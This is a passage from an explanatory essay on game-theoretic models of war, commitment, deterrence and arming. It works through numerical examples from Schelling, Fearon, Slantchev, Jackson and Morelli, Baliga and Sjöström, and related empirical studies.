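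A government also cannot know beforehand how much it would suffer for breaking a pledge. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union removed its missiles but left 15,000 troops behind. Baliga and Sjöström quote Schelling's later remark that whether this was a defeat depended on how people interpreted it. They also discuss the ceremony on 30 September 2022 at which President Putin claimed four regions of Ukraine, parts of which Ukrainian forces still held. They call this a successful commitment if giving up the claim would now do him too much harm, but an outsider can only guess whether it would.

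A state can also place troops where they cannot retreat. Schelling cites Walter Lippmann's comparison of such a force to the plate-glass window of a jewellery shop, which anyone can break, but not quietly. A small force that cannot escape would lose a battle, but its government could hardly abandon it. This mainly helps a state defend what it already has. To win a concession, a state must first put troops on the ground it wants, like the state in Fearon's game that takes its share without asking. Schelling mentions invasions that begin with an advance force too small to reach the objective. The government has staked too much prestige to recall that force, and can then prepare the main force without inviting a threat meant to stop the invasion.

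A government's promise to resist a particular response protects its troops only against that response. In June 1945, French forces occupied a province in northern Italy and announced that they would treat any allied effort to dislodge them as a hostile act. They eventually left, and Schelling thinks the allies got them out by gradual pressure, much as a landlord might shut off a tenant's utilities instead of evicting the tenant by force.

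### Mobilisation

Political scientists distinguish two ways a government can make a threat believable. It can sink costs, spending money it will not recover to show how much it cares about the dispute. Or it can tie its hands by making it worse for itself to back down than to fight, as a leader does with a public pledge. Sunk costs do not commit a government to attacking, because it has lost the money whether or not it attacks.

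Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state pays for mobilisation at once, and that mobilisation also raises its chance of winning, which makes attack more attractive afterwards. In his model, a defender holds some territory and does not know how much a challenger values it. The defender arms first, and the challenger then decides whether to arm. If the challenger arms, the defender either gives way or resists. If the defender resists, the challenger either attacks or backs down. Each side's chance of winning depends on the size of its forces relative to the other's.

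In one of Slantchev's numerical examples, a challenger can value the territory at up to 1, war costs the challenger 0.35, and the defender has spent 0.07 on its forces. If a challenger that values the territory at 0.5 only matched the defender's forces, it would win about half the time, so an attack would bring it 0.25 on average. That is less than the cost of war, so it would back down if the defender resisted. If it instead spent 0.33 on its forces, it would win about 82 per cent of the time. An attack would then bring it 0.41 on average, which is more than the cost of war, so it would attack.

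Including the cost of mobilising, such a war would leave the challenger about 0.27 worse off than if it had never started the crisis, but backing down would leave it 0.33 worse off. Its threat to fight is therefore credible, even though it would never have mobilised if it had expected a war. The mobilised forces have also cut the defender's chance of winning to about 18 per cent, so in this example the defender gives way, even though 13 per cent of the challengers that mobilise at this level are bluffing. The challenger ends up 0.17 better off.

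The tactic can also bind a challenger without making its opponent yield. In Slantchev's other example, war costs the challenger only 0.01, and the defender arms more heavily, spending 0.25. The challenger would now have to spend 0.50 to make the defender give way. Challengers that value the territory at more than 0.55 spend that much and get the territory. Those that value it at between 0.36 and 0.55 spend enough to make themselves willing to fight but too little to make the defender concede, so war follows. The risk of war is 19 per cent at the start and 30 per cent once the challenger has mobilised.

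When the defender in these wars chooses how heavily to arm, it is uncertain how much the challenger values the territory. It can tell this from the size of the challenger's mobilisation before the fighting starts. The two sides still fight because both have armed to the point where they prefer war to giving in. Slantchev concludes that a credible threat prevents war only if it also makes fighting unpleasant enough for the opponent, and that a perfect commitment can make war almost certain if the threatener has misjudged what the opponent will fight for.

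### When both sides commit

In 1982, the economist Vincent Crawford built a formal model of Schelling's crossed letters. Both sides make demands at the same time, and each then learns privately how much it would suffer by backing down. According to Dutta's summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), the two sides can fail to agree, and if a side is unlikely to suffer much by backing down, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

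Some risk of conflict remains even when most commitments are weak, because each side is tempted to demand more than it would if the other's pledge were firm. Suppose that A and B each hold half of a disputed good, that war would leave each with an expected 0.4, and that B has pledged to accept no less than its half. If A demands 0.6 and its own commitment holds, it gains 0.1 when B's pledge fails and loses 0.1 when B's pledge also holds and they go to war. The larger demand is therefore worth making whenever B's pledge is more likely to fail than to hold.

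In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen added a small cost of trying to commit to the bargaining model. Baliga and Sjöström describe their result and adapt it to war. With this cost, states don't make moderate pledges, even ones that would be firm, because a state gains nothing by bearing the cost to insist on half when its opponent would leave it half anyway. Each side instead tries to commit to the largest demand that an uncommitted opponent would accept. War follows if both succeed, so if each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of war is q².

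In the example, the largest such demand is 0.6, because conceding it leaves the other side with the 0.4 it expects from war. If only one attempt succeeds, the other side concedes. If neither does, the status quo stands, and if both do, the two sides fight. The table shows the results from Baliga and Sjöström's formulas, before subtracting the cost of the attempt.

| | Each attempt succeeds half the time (q = 0.5) | Each attempt succeeds nine times in ten (q = 0.9) |
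|---|---|---|
| Neither side attempts | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| Only A attempts | A 0.55, B 0.45 | A 0.59, B 0.41 |
| Both attempt | 0.475 each | 0.419 each |
| Chance of war if both attempt | 25 per cent | 81 per cent |

When both sides try to commit, better commitment devices make both worse off. Each side is as likely to win a concession as to make one, so concessions cancel out on average, but more reliable devices make war more frequent, and war reduces their combined payoff. Yet neither side gains by holding back. At q = 0.9, a state whose opponent tries to commit gets 0.419 if it also tries and 0.41 if it holds back.

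Schelling thought that the danger of both sides committing would discourage commitments, but here it does not, because the maximum demand leaves a side that concedes no better off than a side that fights. If A's commitment succeeds, B gets 0.4 on average whether or not B has also committed, so B loses nothing by trying to commit and may gain if A's attempt fails. If A demanded only 0.55, B would do better by conceding than by fighting, and at q = 0.9 B would not try to commit. But if A expects B not to try, A does better to demand the full 0.6.

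Each state also has a reason to improve its devices. Suppose both begin with a chance of success of q = 0.5, and A alone raises its chance to 0.9. A's average rises from 0.475 to 0.495, and B's falls to 0.415. If B then catches up, its average recovers slightly to 0.419, and A's falls to the same level. The states could avoid this outcome by agreeing beforehand not to commit. Baliga and Sjöström assume they cannot make such an agreement, following Schelling's view that committing is part of the bargaining itself.

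The result holds only if attempting to commit costs little. At q = 0.9, both sides attempt only if an attempt costs each of them less than 0.009, which is under a tenth of what a war would cost. If an attempt costs more than that but less than 0.09, there are stable outcomes in which one side attempts, the other holds back, and no war follows. At an attempt cost of 0.01, more reliable devices could prevent a war, because both sides would attempt at q = 0.5 but one might hold back at q = 0.9. Speeches cost little enough for the pessimistic case to apply, but mobilisation may well cost too much.

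However, the model does not determine which side holds back. The problem is clearest when attempts never fail. In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) find that when irrevocable commitments cost little, either one side takes all the gains from agreement or, if the two behave alike, they very probably fail to agree. In the running example with an attempt cost of 0.01, two states that behave alike would each commit 90 per cent of the time and fight 81 per cent of the time. At a cost of 0.001, they would fight 98 per cent of the time.

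With more than two parties, the outcome of bargaining can depend on how many of them must consent to an agreement. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* extends the analysis to groups whose members can declare that they will reject any proposal giving them less than a chosen share. An equilibrium with wasteful bargaining always exists if everyone must consent, but never under majority rule. A peace settlement among several states looks more like unanimity, since any of them could go on fighting.

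### Committing in the laboratory

People in experiments are less greedy than these models assume. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs divide 12 euros. One person proposed a division and the other accepted or refused. After a refusal, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make a binding commitment to refuse anything below a chosen amount. A responder who cared only about money should have insisted on 10 euros, which would leave the proposer no worse off than after a refusal. Instead, responders insisted on about half, or a little more.

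In another version, both people could commit at the same time. They mostly demanded about half each, so their demands were compatible, and in the later rounds almost every pair reached an agreement. Without commitments, refusals remained common. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain this best. The experiment is evidence against the assumption that everyone who can commit demands the maximum. But the participants had an obvious fair division, whereas states in a territorial dispute often disagree about what would be fair.

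A related experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Chlaß and Miettinen discuss, gives weaker support for committing first. Proposers conceded more to responders whose commitments were credible, as Schelling would expect. But responders committed themselves in much the same way whether or not they would first learn of the proposer's own commitment. The advantage of going first depends on the other side noticing the commitment and holding back, which these responders did not do.

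### Commitments that wear off

Real commitments often weaken with time, as the public loses interest or a government changes. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, study commitments that may lapse at any moment, after which a negotiator can make a new one. Both sides begin with incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment lapses. They then reach an agreement, so bargaining is delayed but doesn't break down permanently. The terms are more equal when commitments tend to lapse faster.

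If commitments last for only one round of offers, they affect who gets more but don't delay agreement. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both sides commit before each round. Committing slightly reduces a side's payoff, and the reduction grows with the share it insists on. The side about to make an offer has no reason to commit, since it can offer whatever the other side insists on and keep the rest. The other side therefore insists on as much as it can without making the proposer prefer to wait for the next round.

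This is encouraging for disputes in which the parties can wait. A strike or a frozen border dispute may last until one side's commitment lapses. A commitment to attack on a fixed date leaves less time, because the attack may begin before either side's commitment lapses.

### Pretending to be obstinate

A government may also gain the advantage of a commitment without making one, if others think it might be unable to compromise. Schelling describes a man who knocks on a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul developed a formal theory of this kind of reputation in 2000. In such models, as Miettinen and Perea summarise them, one side is unsure whether the other is a stubborn type that will never accept less than a certain share, and an ordinary bargainer can exploit this doubt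 by acting like the stubborn type.

Even a small chance that a leader is obstinate can be enough to make an opponent concede. Suppose that 5 per cent of leaders are obstinate, and that an ordinary leader would give way half the time in each round of talks. The chance that a leader is obstinate rises to about 10 per cent after one round without a concession, 30 per cent after three and 63 per cent after five. An opponent who would lose by waiting for an obstinate leader to change course will eventually concede. Ordinary leaders can foresee this, so they have a reason to hold out as well.

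The hawkish dispositions described earlier therefore help leaders who do not share them, because pretending to be obstinate works only if some leaders truly are. But if both sides pretend, each waits for the other to give way, and this delay is the usual drawback of imitation in these models. Between states that are already mobilised, delay could also give a local commander time to start a war that neither government wanted.

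A reputation for obstinacy helps less against an opponent with a good alternative to waiting. Miettinen and Perea cite work by Compte and Jehiel showing that such alternatives can remove the reputation's effect on bargaining. If a state would do better by breaking off talks than by accepting an obstinate opponent's demands, it will leave once it believes its opponent is obstinate. An ordinary leader who was only pretending to be obstinate then gains nothing from the pretense.

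## The case that deterrence removes the reward

So far, the threatened side's options have been to meet the demand, refuse it, choose a hawkish leader of its own or make a commitment. It can also change what each side expects from a war, by buying arms or making an attack more expensive. If it does so before the other side makes its demand, the other side may gain much less from a hawkish leader or a binding threat.

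### What a defender's arms take away

In the running example, A wins with probability 0.6, each side's cost of war is 0.1, and A holds 0.4 of the good. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total arms, and A has 3 units and B has 2. If B buys one more unit, A's chance of winning falls to 0.5. War is then worth 0.4 to A, which is what it already holds, so B no longer has to concede anything to keep A from attacking.

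The table shows how much A can gain on top of its 0.4 as B arms. B makes the offers, except in the last column.

| B's arms (A has 3) | A's chance of winning | Bargaining range | Gain if A's leader counts the full cost of war | Gain if A's leader ignores the cost of war | Gain if A binds itself to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
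| 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B can stop an ordinary leader by matching A's arms. B needs 1.5 times as many arms as A to stop a leader who ignores the cost of war, and more than twice as many to make a binding threat worthless. Arming therefore works better against hawkishness than against commitment.

B may also find full protection too expensive. If a unit of arms costs 0.05 of the good, B gains by going from 2 units to 5 against an A that has bound itself, but a sixth unit would save it only about 0.04. A can then demand 0.475 instead of 0.7. A can buy arms too, and neither side wants to change its arms once both have 5 units. A then demands 0.6. After paying for its 2 extra units, A is only 0.1 better off than under the status quo, while its binding threat would have gained it 0.3 if B had not bought more arms. B has spent 0.15 and ends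 up with 0.25, less than the 0.3 it would have kept if neither had bought more arms.

B can also fortify its border so that an attack costs A more. If A's cost rises from 0.1 to 0.2, war is worth only 0.4 to A, and an ordinary leader wins nothing. But a leader who ignores the cost of war still wins 0.2. A leader who makes a binding threat still wins 0.3, because the most A can demand depends on B's cost.

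A promise to resist works best when combined with arms. At the original odds, B could only hold A to 0.5 by binding itself first. With equal arms, that figure falls to 0.4, so B can refuse to concede anything and A has no reason to attack.

### When both countries choose their arms

*Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli 2009) models arming and war together. In each period, two countries simultaneously choose how much of their resources to spend on arms, and they consume the rest. They then see each other's arms, and either can start a war. A war ends the game, and the winner takes part of what the loser would have produced from then on. If neither attacks, both arm afresh in the next period. In the basic version, neither country can pay the other to keep the peace.

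An example in an earlier working paper of the same name, Jackson and Morelli (2007), shows how the outcome depends on the cost of war. Each country has 100 to spend in each period, and both discount the future so that all later periods together count as much as the present one. The winner of a war takes half of the loser's later output, and the other half is lost. As before, a country's chance of winning equals its share of the arms.

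If war costs each country less than 12.5, there is an equilibrium in which they fight at once, even though they are evenly matched. Each expects a war and spends 37.5 on arms. If they kept the same arms and stayed at peace, each would have 62.5 in every later period. A war gives each an even chance of 150 or nothing, which is 75 on average. The war destroys half of the loser's output, but the winner never has to arm again. Jackson and Morelli point out that each country arms this heavily only because it expects the other to.

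If war costs each country 50 or more, both can stay unarmed. Even a country sure to win would take only 50 from the other, so it has nothing to gain by attacking.

Between these two figures, war is neither certain nor impossible in any period. Constant peace is unstable because arms are expensive. Suppose that war costs 30 and both countries always spend 37.5 on arms. Both then strictly prefer peace, so each wants to cut its spending, and either could cut to about 24 for a period without provoking an attack. But if both disarmed completely, either could gain by buying a few arms and attacking. No fixed level of arms removes both the incentive to cut spending and the incentive to attack, except when war costs exactly 12.5 and both countries are indifferent between peace and war.

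An earlier model by Powell produced lasting peace. Its countries take turns arming, and each knows that the other will see its choice and respond before it can change that choice. Jackson and Morelli conclude that war becomes inevitable if a country can still adjust some part of its forces when the other responds. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the weapons, since a country can move troops faster than it can build a fleet.

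### Why some countries arm only to deter

Jackson and Morelli prove that in the middle range every symmetric equilibrium includes three levels of arms, which they call dove, hawk and deterrent. Countries at the dove level never attack and are sometimes attacked. Countries at the hawk level attack doves and are never attacked. Countries choose the deterrent level to protect themselves from hawks, but they could do better with fewer arms if there were no hawks.

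A numerical example shows how the levels of arms spending support each other. Resources and spoils are the same as in the last example, but countries can spend only 0, 10 or 20 on arms, and war costs each side 5. A country that spends 20 beats an unarmed one 90 per cent of the time, but beats one that spends 10 only 55 per cent of the time. A country that spends 10 beats an unarmed one 60 per cent of the time. The model's formulas then imply that a quarter of countries go unarmed, five eighths spend 10 and one eighth spend 20. These fractions can be shares of the world's countries, or the chances that any one country chooses each level.

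War breaks out only when a country that has spent 20 meets an unarmed one. The chance of this between any two countries is 1 in 16 per period, so the odds of a war within eleven periods are about even, and peace can last much longer.

In this equilibrium the heavily armed countries do no better than the others. Such a country gains 40 by attacking an unarmed one, but it meets one only a quarter of the time, so its expected gain is 10. This equals the extra cost of its arms compared with those of a country that only deters. All three choices are therefore worth 180, whereas two countries that could trust each other to stay unarmed would have 200 each. Here the view that deterrence removes the reward for aggression holds exactly, although deterrence does not prevent all wars.

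Without the middle level of arms, the pattern would not last. Heavy arms would let a country conquer an unarmed opponent and deter a heavily armed one, so they would be the better choice against either, and no country would go unarmed. But once all countries were heavily armed and at peace, each could save money by arming slightly less.

Better weapons for strong countries can make war rarer in this model. If a country that spends 20 beats an unarmed one 95 per cent of the time instead of 90, the chance of war per period falls from 6.3 to 4.8 per cent, because fewer countries go unarmed and fewer arm heavily. Raising the cost of war has a less clear effect. If the cost to each side rises from 5 to 10, fewer countries arm heavily but more go unarmed, and the chance of war in this example rises slightly, to 6.7 per cent. Jackson and Morelli make no general claim about the direction of this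 effect.

### A better chance of settlement

The model changes if a heavily armed country and an unarmed one can sometimes reach a binding settlement. Jackson and Morelli assume that the unarmed country then pays just enough to prevent the attack (40 in the example). Countries choose their arms before they know whether a settlement will be possible.

If the chance of a settlement is one half, being unarmed becomes less dangerous. To restore the balance, the share of heavily armed countries rises from 12.5 to 16.7 per cent and the share at the deterrent level falls from 62.5 to 58.3 per cent. Heavily armed countries then meet unarmed ones in 8.3 per cent of periods instead of 6.3, but half of these disputes end in a payment, so the chance of war falls from 6.3 to 4.2 per cent. Arms levels vary more, and war is more likely than before whenever a settlement turns out to be impossible. The average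 country still gets 180. Heavily armed countries now win concessions without fighting, but competition among them still leaves them no better off than a country that only deters.

In the working paper, but not the published article, Jackson and Morelli compare this prediction with records of wars and disputes from 1816 to 2000. Disputes per country and the spread of military personnel per head both rose, while wars per country fell, though the fall in wars is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The fit is loose, because the number of countries and the technology of war changed greatly over the period. They also note that explicit negotiated settlements became less common, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on settlement.

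### When deterring costs more than fighting

A country that deters an attack has to go on paying for its arms. Powell sets this running cost against the cost of a war that would remove the threat. For two very patient states, at least one prefers to attack if

d < m₁ + m₂ + (1 − d) × a

where d is the fraction of the two states' combined resources that a war destroys for good, m₁ and m₂ are the fractions they spend on arms in every period, and a is the advantage of being the attacker. That advantage is the difference between state 1's chance of winning when it arms for an attack and its chance when the other side does.

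If two equal states split 100 each period and each spends 5 on arms, peace leaves each with 45. A war at even odds that destroys 8 would leave the winner with 92 in every later period and no enemy to arm against. Fighting is therefore worth 46 on average to each state, so both prefer it to peace. If the attacker's chance of winning is 55 per cent, the attacker prefers war even when it would destroy up to 18.

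Powell's example is a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower apparently thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union. But he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that it might then have a duty to choose the best moment to start the war.

The United States did not start that war. Average figures suggest that deterring is usually cheaper. Benmelech and Monteiro, in *The Economic Consequences of War*, studied 115 conflicts in 145 countries and found that real output falls by 13 per cent on average and has not recovered ten years later. Average military spending is about 2.7 per cent of output. If two equal countries spent at that rate and a war cut the output of both by 13 per cent, attacking would be worthwhile, by Powell's formula, only if a were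 above about 0.12. The comparison is rough because the 13 per cent includes civil wars, which do more damage than wars between states.

A war also has to remove the threat permanently, which most wars don't do. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2006) counts 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, and 67 of them ended without a total military victory for either side. A state that fights and then settles bears the cost of the war and may still have to arm afterwards.

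Even so, the burden of deterrence can last for years. *Guns and Butter* (Marzian and Trebesch, 2026) finds that taxes stay higher for 15 years or more after countries rearm, with little sign of cuts in social spending. A hawkish opponent makes the burden heavier. In the running example, B needs 3 units of arms against an ordinary leader and 7 against a binding threat. Having to keep that many arms permanently brings B closer to preferring an attack, so A may get a war instead of a concession.

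### Threatening to fight on

Arms deter only if the attacker expects the defender to use them for long enough. Leventoğlu and Slantchev model war as a series of battles with a chance to negotiate before each. A side that agrees to peace can still launch a surprise attack, and it runs no risk of collapse during that attack. Peace holds only if each side expects a surprise attack to lead to enough further fighting to make the attack unprofitable.

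In the numerical example, each side starts with resources of 30 and they dispute a prize of 12. Each side loses 1 in every battle, and each battle has an 18 per cent chance of ending the war with one side's collapse, after which the survivor takes everything. With full information and a chance to settle at every stage, they still fight twelve battles before they can make peace. By then they have jointly lost 24, twice the value of the prize. The chance that both survive to reach this settlement is only about 9 per cent.

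The last two stages show why they cannot settle sooner. Before the twelfth battle they have 50 left between them and could take 25 each. But both know that if one attacked, they would make peace straight afterwards. A surprise attack therefore brings an 18 per cent chance of 48 and otherwise an equal settlement worth 24, or about 28.3 on average. Since this is more than 25, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. One battle later they have 48 between them, or 24 each. A surprise attack then would lead to a longer run of battles before the next chance of peace, so it is worth slightly less than 24 and the peace holds.

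If each side began with 25 instead of 30, they would fight seven battles. They could avoid all seven if both could commit to answering a surprise attack with a fight to the finish, but they cannot, because after an attack both would prefer to negotiate. Unlike a commitment to attack unless the other side pays, this commitment would protect a settlement without winning either side better terms.

Such a promise also has limits. With the original 30 each, the first five battles would still happen even if a fight to the finish were certain, because there is so much to win that a surprise attack is worth the risk.

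### What military spending does to the number of wars

If arms deter, countries that spend more on them should fight less, at least once their opponents have had time to respond. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) tested this on 161 countries over 75 years, combining spending figures with a record of 299 armed conflicts. Each conflict killed at least 25 people a year in battle, and most were civil wars.

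Benmelech and Monteiro compared each country with itself over time, allowing for worldwide trends and for whether the country was already in conflict. They asked whether higher military spending in one year went with more or less conflict in each of the next twenty. Governments buy arms when they expect a war, which makes arms look more dangerous than they are, and the study has no outside source of variation in spending to correct for this. Benmelech and Monteiro say that their long-run estimates are not causal and treat them as upper limits, so the true effect may be a larger reduction in conflict. The bias could also run the other way, since a country that grows richer may both spend more and have fewer rebellions, but allowing for national income hardly changes the results.

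Higher military spending does not raise the risk of conflict in the first few years, contrary to the fear that a build-up provokes war. A 12 per cent increase, a typical yearly change, goes with a fall of 2 to 2.4 per cent in the probability of conflict after ten years or more. A country that raised its spending by 12 per cent a year for ten years would roughly triple it, and its probability of conflict would fall by 8.3 per cent, or from about 26 to 24 per cent for an average country.

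The fall comes from conflicts between governments and domestic armed groups, especially in ethnically polarised countries. The comparison across countries shows no effect on wars between states, the main subject of the bargaining models. Among democracies, a 12 per cent increase goes with 3.6 per cent less conflict, and among autocracies with 0.8 per cent more. Benmelech and Monteiro take this as a sign that autocracies more often arm in order to attack.

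They also looked at pairs of countries and found that the two countries' joint spending has no significant effect on direct wars between them. When the definition of conflict includes support for each other's enemies, an 11 per cent rise in joint spending goes with a fall in conflict of about 5 per cent ten years later. This sample contains only pairs that came into conflict at some point, so it leaves out any pair in which deterrence always worked. The effect disappears when all pairs are included.

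Benmelech and Monteiro conclude that arms make war much more destructive but only slightly less frequent. Their evidence supports the second claim better than the first. A 12 per cent increase in the joint spending of all parties to a conflict goes with 1.8 per cent more battle deaths, which is proportionally no larger than the fall in the probability of conflict. A country that spends 12 per cent more suffers 3.4 per cent fewer deaths of its own and is only about half a per cent more likely to win. They suggest that arms prevent few wars because conflict tends to persist, with conflict in one year being the best predictor of conflict in the next.

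The frequency of war is an incomplete test of whether deterrence removes the reward for hawkishness. In the running example, A loses a concession of 0.1 when B matches A's arms. There is no war before or after, so a study that counts wars would find that B's arms had no effect.

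## Whether costlier war means less war

In the examples so far, a higher cost of war has mostly restrained the side considering an attack. But a country that would suffer badly in a war will also give up more to avoid one, which makes it a more tempting target for threats. Costlier war means less war in some models and more in others, depending on whose cost rises, which sides can commit themselves, and what they know about each other.

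### An opponent with a hidden cost

In the running example, A wins a war with probability 0.6. Suppose A can make one binding demand and knows only that B's cost of war lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. This is a simple case of the general problem that Fearon analyses.

If A demands 0.6 plus some extra amount t, B fights if its cost is below t and gives way otherwise, so the chance of war is t/0.2. A slightly larger demand brings A a little more whenever B gives way. But it also provokes some opponents who would have accepted a smaller demand, and each time that happens A loses the extra t and bears its own cost of war as well. These effects balance when

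t = (0.2 − A's cost) / 2

| A's cost | A's best demand | Chance of war | What A gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 50 per cent | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 25 per cent | 0.6125 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |

Here a higher cost of war for A means less war. If war costs A nothing, A makes a demand that B refuses half the time. If war costs A 0.2 or more, A demands only 0.6, which B accepts even if war would cost B nothing.

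Fearon proves that, under fairly broad conditions, a state in A's position always runs some risk of war if its own cost is low enough. The two sides can agree completely about who is stronger and still fight, because A may misjudge how much B minds fighting. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström take an example from the historian Geoffrey Blainey. In January 1778 Joseph of Austria quietly sent troops into Bavaria, expecting that Frederick of Prussia, who was old and had gout, would not fight over it, but Frederick did.

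A hawkish leader does not help A here. If war costs A 0.1 but its leader ignores that cost, the leader demands 0.7 instead of 0.65. This doubles the chance of war and lowers A's average payoff from 0.6125 to 0.6. A hawk helped in the earlier examples because the other side could see how hawkish the leader was and conceded more to avoid war. Here A's demand is already binding, so B's answer depends only on the demand and on B's own cost.

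### Better terms at a higher risk

The side with the hidden cost does gain from being willing to fight. Banks (1990), in *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games*, considers bargaining in which only one side knows what it would gain from war. The more that side would gain, the better its settlement if the dispute ends in one, and the more likely war becomes. This holds whatever the rules of the bargaining, including who makes the offers and how many there are.

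To see why better terms and a higher risk go together, suppose that B can either accept a share of 0.35 at once or hold out for 0.4 with a 50 per cent risk of war. B expects 0.4 minus its cost from a war, so holding out is worth 0.4 minus half its cost, which is more than 0.35 if the cost is below 0.1. If B's cost were higher, it would value the extra 0.05 just as much, but war would be worse for it. If B could get 0.4 without the risk, it would ask for it whatever its cost, and A would have no reason to believe that the cost was low.

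Every B therefore has a reason to pretend that war would cost it little. Fearon adds a stage to his model, before A makes its demand, in which B can announce what it would fight for. If B loses nothing by making the announcement, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war stays the same (at least if A does not choose its demands at random). In July 1914 Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to say this whether or not it meant to fight. The German foreign secretary had already written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

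Actions that risk war are more convincing, but they can also start the one they are meant to prevent. Fearon notes that a state may mobilise and accept some risk of war simply to show that it would fight if it got poor terms.

Banks's result assumes that states cannot change what they would gain from a war while bargaining, but in Slantchev's model they can, by mobilising. A state that cares more about a territory may then expect to gain less from a war than a state that cares less but has armed more heavily. Whether the state that cares more fights more often depends on how much each has armed by the end of the crisis.

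### When both sides can challenge

In Fearon's model, only A can make a demand. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) let both sides make demands and find that a higher cost of war can then make war more likely.

Each side begins with a share of a disputed territory. Both then choose at the same time whether to challenge the other by claiming a larger share. A challenge is like ordering the army to cross the existing line, and the challenger cannot withdraw it. If neither side challenges, the status quo stands. If both do, they fight. If only one does, the other can concede the claim or fight, and if it fights, the challenger has a first-mover advantage.

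A challenge also has its own cost, such as the expense of the operation and any sanctions that follow. Each leader knows only their own cost, which can be negative if looking tough helps them at home. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1962 border war between China and India. Mao was dealing with the failure of collective farming, and Indian critics were attacking Nehru's policy of friendship with China after the repression in Tibet. Neither leader could easily tell how much the other needed to appear firm. Both sent forces into mostly empty frontier regions, and neither could back down once these forces met.

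As in the earlier models of commitment, a challenger should claim the most that the other side will concede. So each side effectively chooses between making this largest claim, which Baliga and Sjöström call Hawk, and making no claim, which they call Dove.

They give no numerical example of what follows, so this one applies their formulas. Suppose the two sides are equally strong, each holds half of the territory, and each values a share at its square root, as in the earlier example of dislike of risk. War costs each side 0.1, and moving first raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. A side that faces a lone challenger would win 40 per cent of the time, so war is worth 0.3 to it. It will accept a share of 0.09, whose square root is 0.3, so the challenger claims the other 0.91. The table shows what each combination is worth to one side, before subtracting the cost of making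 a challenge.

| | The other side challenges | The other side does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 0.40 (war) | 0.95 (the other side concedes) |
| Do nothing | 0.30 (concede) | 0.71 (status quo) |

A side gains 0.10 by challenging if the other side also challenges, and about 0.25 if the other side does nothing. It challenges if its expected gain exceeds its cost of challenging. Suppose each side's cost is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. Each side then challenges 58 per cent of the time. They fight when both challenge, which happens about 34 per cent of the time.

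The next table shows what happens if war becomes more expensive for both sides and everything else stays the same.

| Cost of war to each side | Share left to a side that concedes | Gain from challenging if the other side challenges | Gain from challenging if it does nothing | Chance that each side challenges | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 58 per cent | 34 per cent |
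| 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 59 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.29 | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |

As the cost of war rises from 0.1 to 0.4, a threatened side becomes willing to concede more, until it would rather lose everything than fight. A challenger therefore gains more when the other side does nothing. The higher cost does not discourage a challenge when the other side challenges too, because fighting and conceding get worse by the same amount. Conceding gets worse because the challenger can claim more, and the difference between the two stays at 0.10.

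Once a threatened side would already concede everything, a higher cost of war cannot make it concede more. It only makes fighting worse, so challenges become less attractive and war becomes rarer. This is Baliga and Sjöström's Proposition 2. For two sides that are alike apart from their costs of challenging, the chance of war rises with the cost of war until that cost and the first-mover advantage add up to one half, and then falls. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström report only the rise because they assume that a threatened state would rather fight than lose everything.

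In this example, the chance of war rises only from 33 to 35 per cent, even starting from a war that costs almost nothing, and then falls by 10 percentage points. With a narrower range of challenge costs, from −0.4 to 0.4, the chance follows a similar pattern, at 47 per cent when war costs 0.1, 49 per cent when it costs 0.4 and 25 per cent when it costs 0.8. So the result is better evidence that making war costlier may fail to prevent it than that doing so will make war much more likely. Damage can also increase even when war becomes less likely. In the main example, each side's average loss from war rises from 0.03 to 0.14 and then to 0.20, because the cost of each war grows faster than the chance of war falls.

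Baliga and Sjöström connect the rise and fall to the stability-instability paradox, an idea from nuclear strategy that they trace to Basil Liddell Hart and Glenn Snyder. The paradox is usually that fear of an all-out war keeps two nuclear powers from starting one but makes smaller provocations safer, since each expects the other to tolerate them. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this explains many of the challenges and proxy wars of the Cold War. During the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev assured a visiting American that the United States had too little at stake there to justify a war. When the visitor asked whether the same was true of the Soviet Union, Khrushchev agreed, but said that the Americans would be the ones crossing a frontier.

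The model matches the paradox only loosely, because the paradox is usually about small wars becoming more common while large ones become rarer, and the model contains only one size of war. It does explain Khrushchev's confidence. When war would be costly, a challenge is attractive to whichever side can leave the other to decide whether to fight.

The model also covers only one encounter, and states that expect another may be more careful. A state that loses territory has more reason to challenge later and less to lose by doing so. In Baliga and Sjöström's two-round example, states that care only about the present each challenge 20 per cent of the time in the first round and fight 4 per cent of the time. If they care equally about both rounds, neither challenges in the first. Far-sighted states may still challenge if they are strong and begin with very little.

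### Fear and the lack of it

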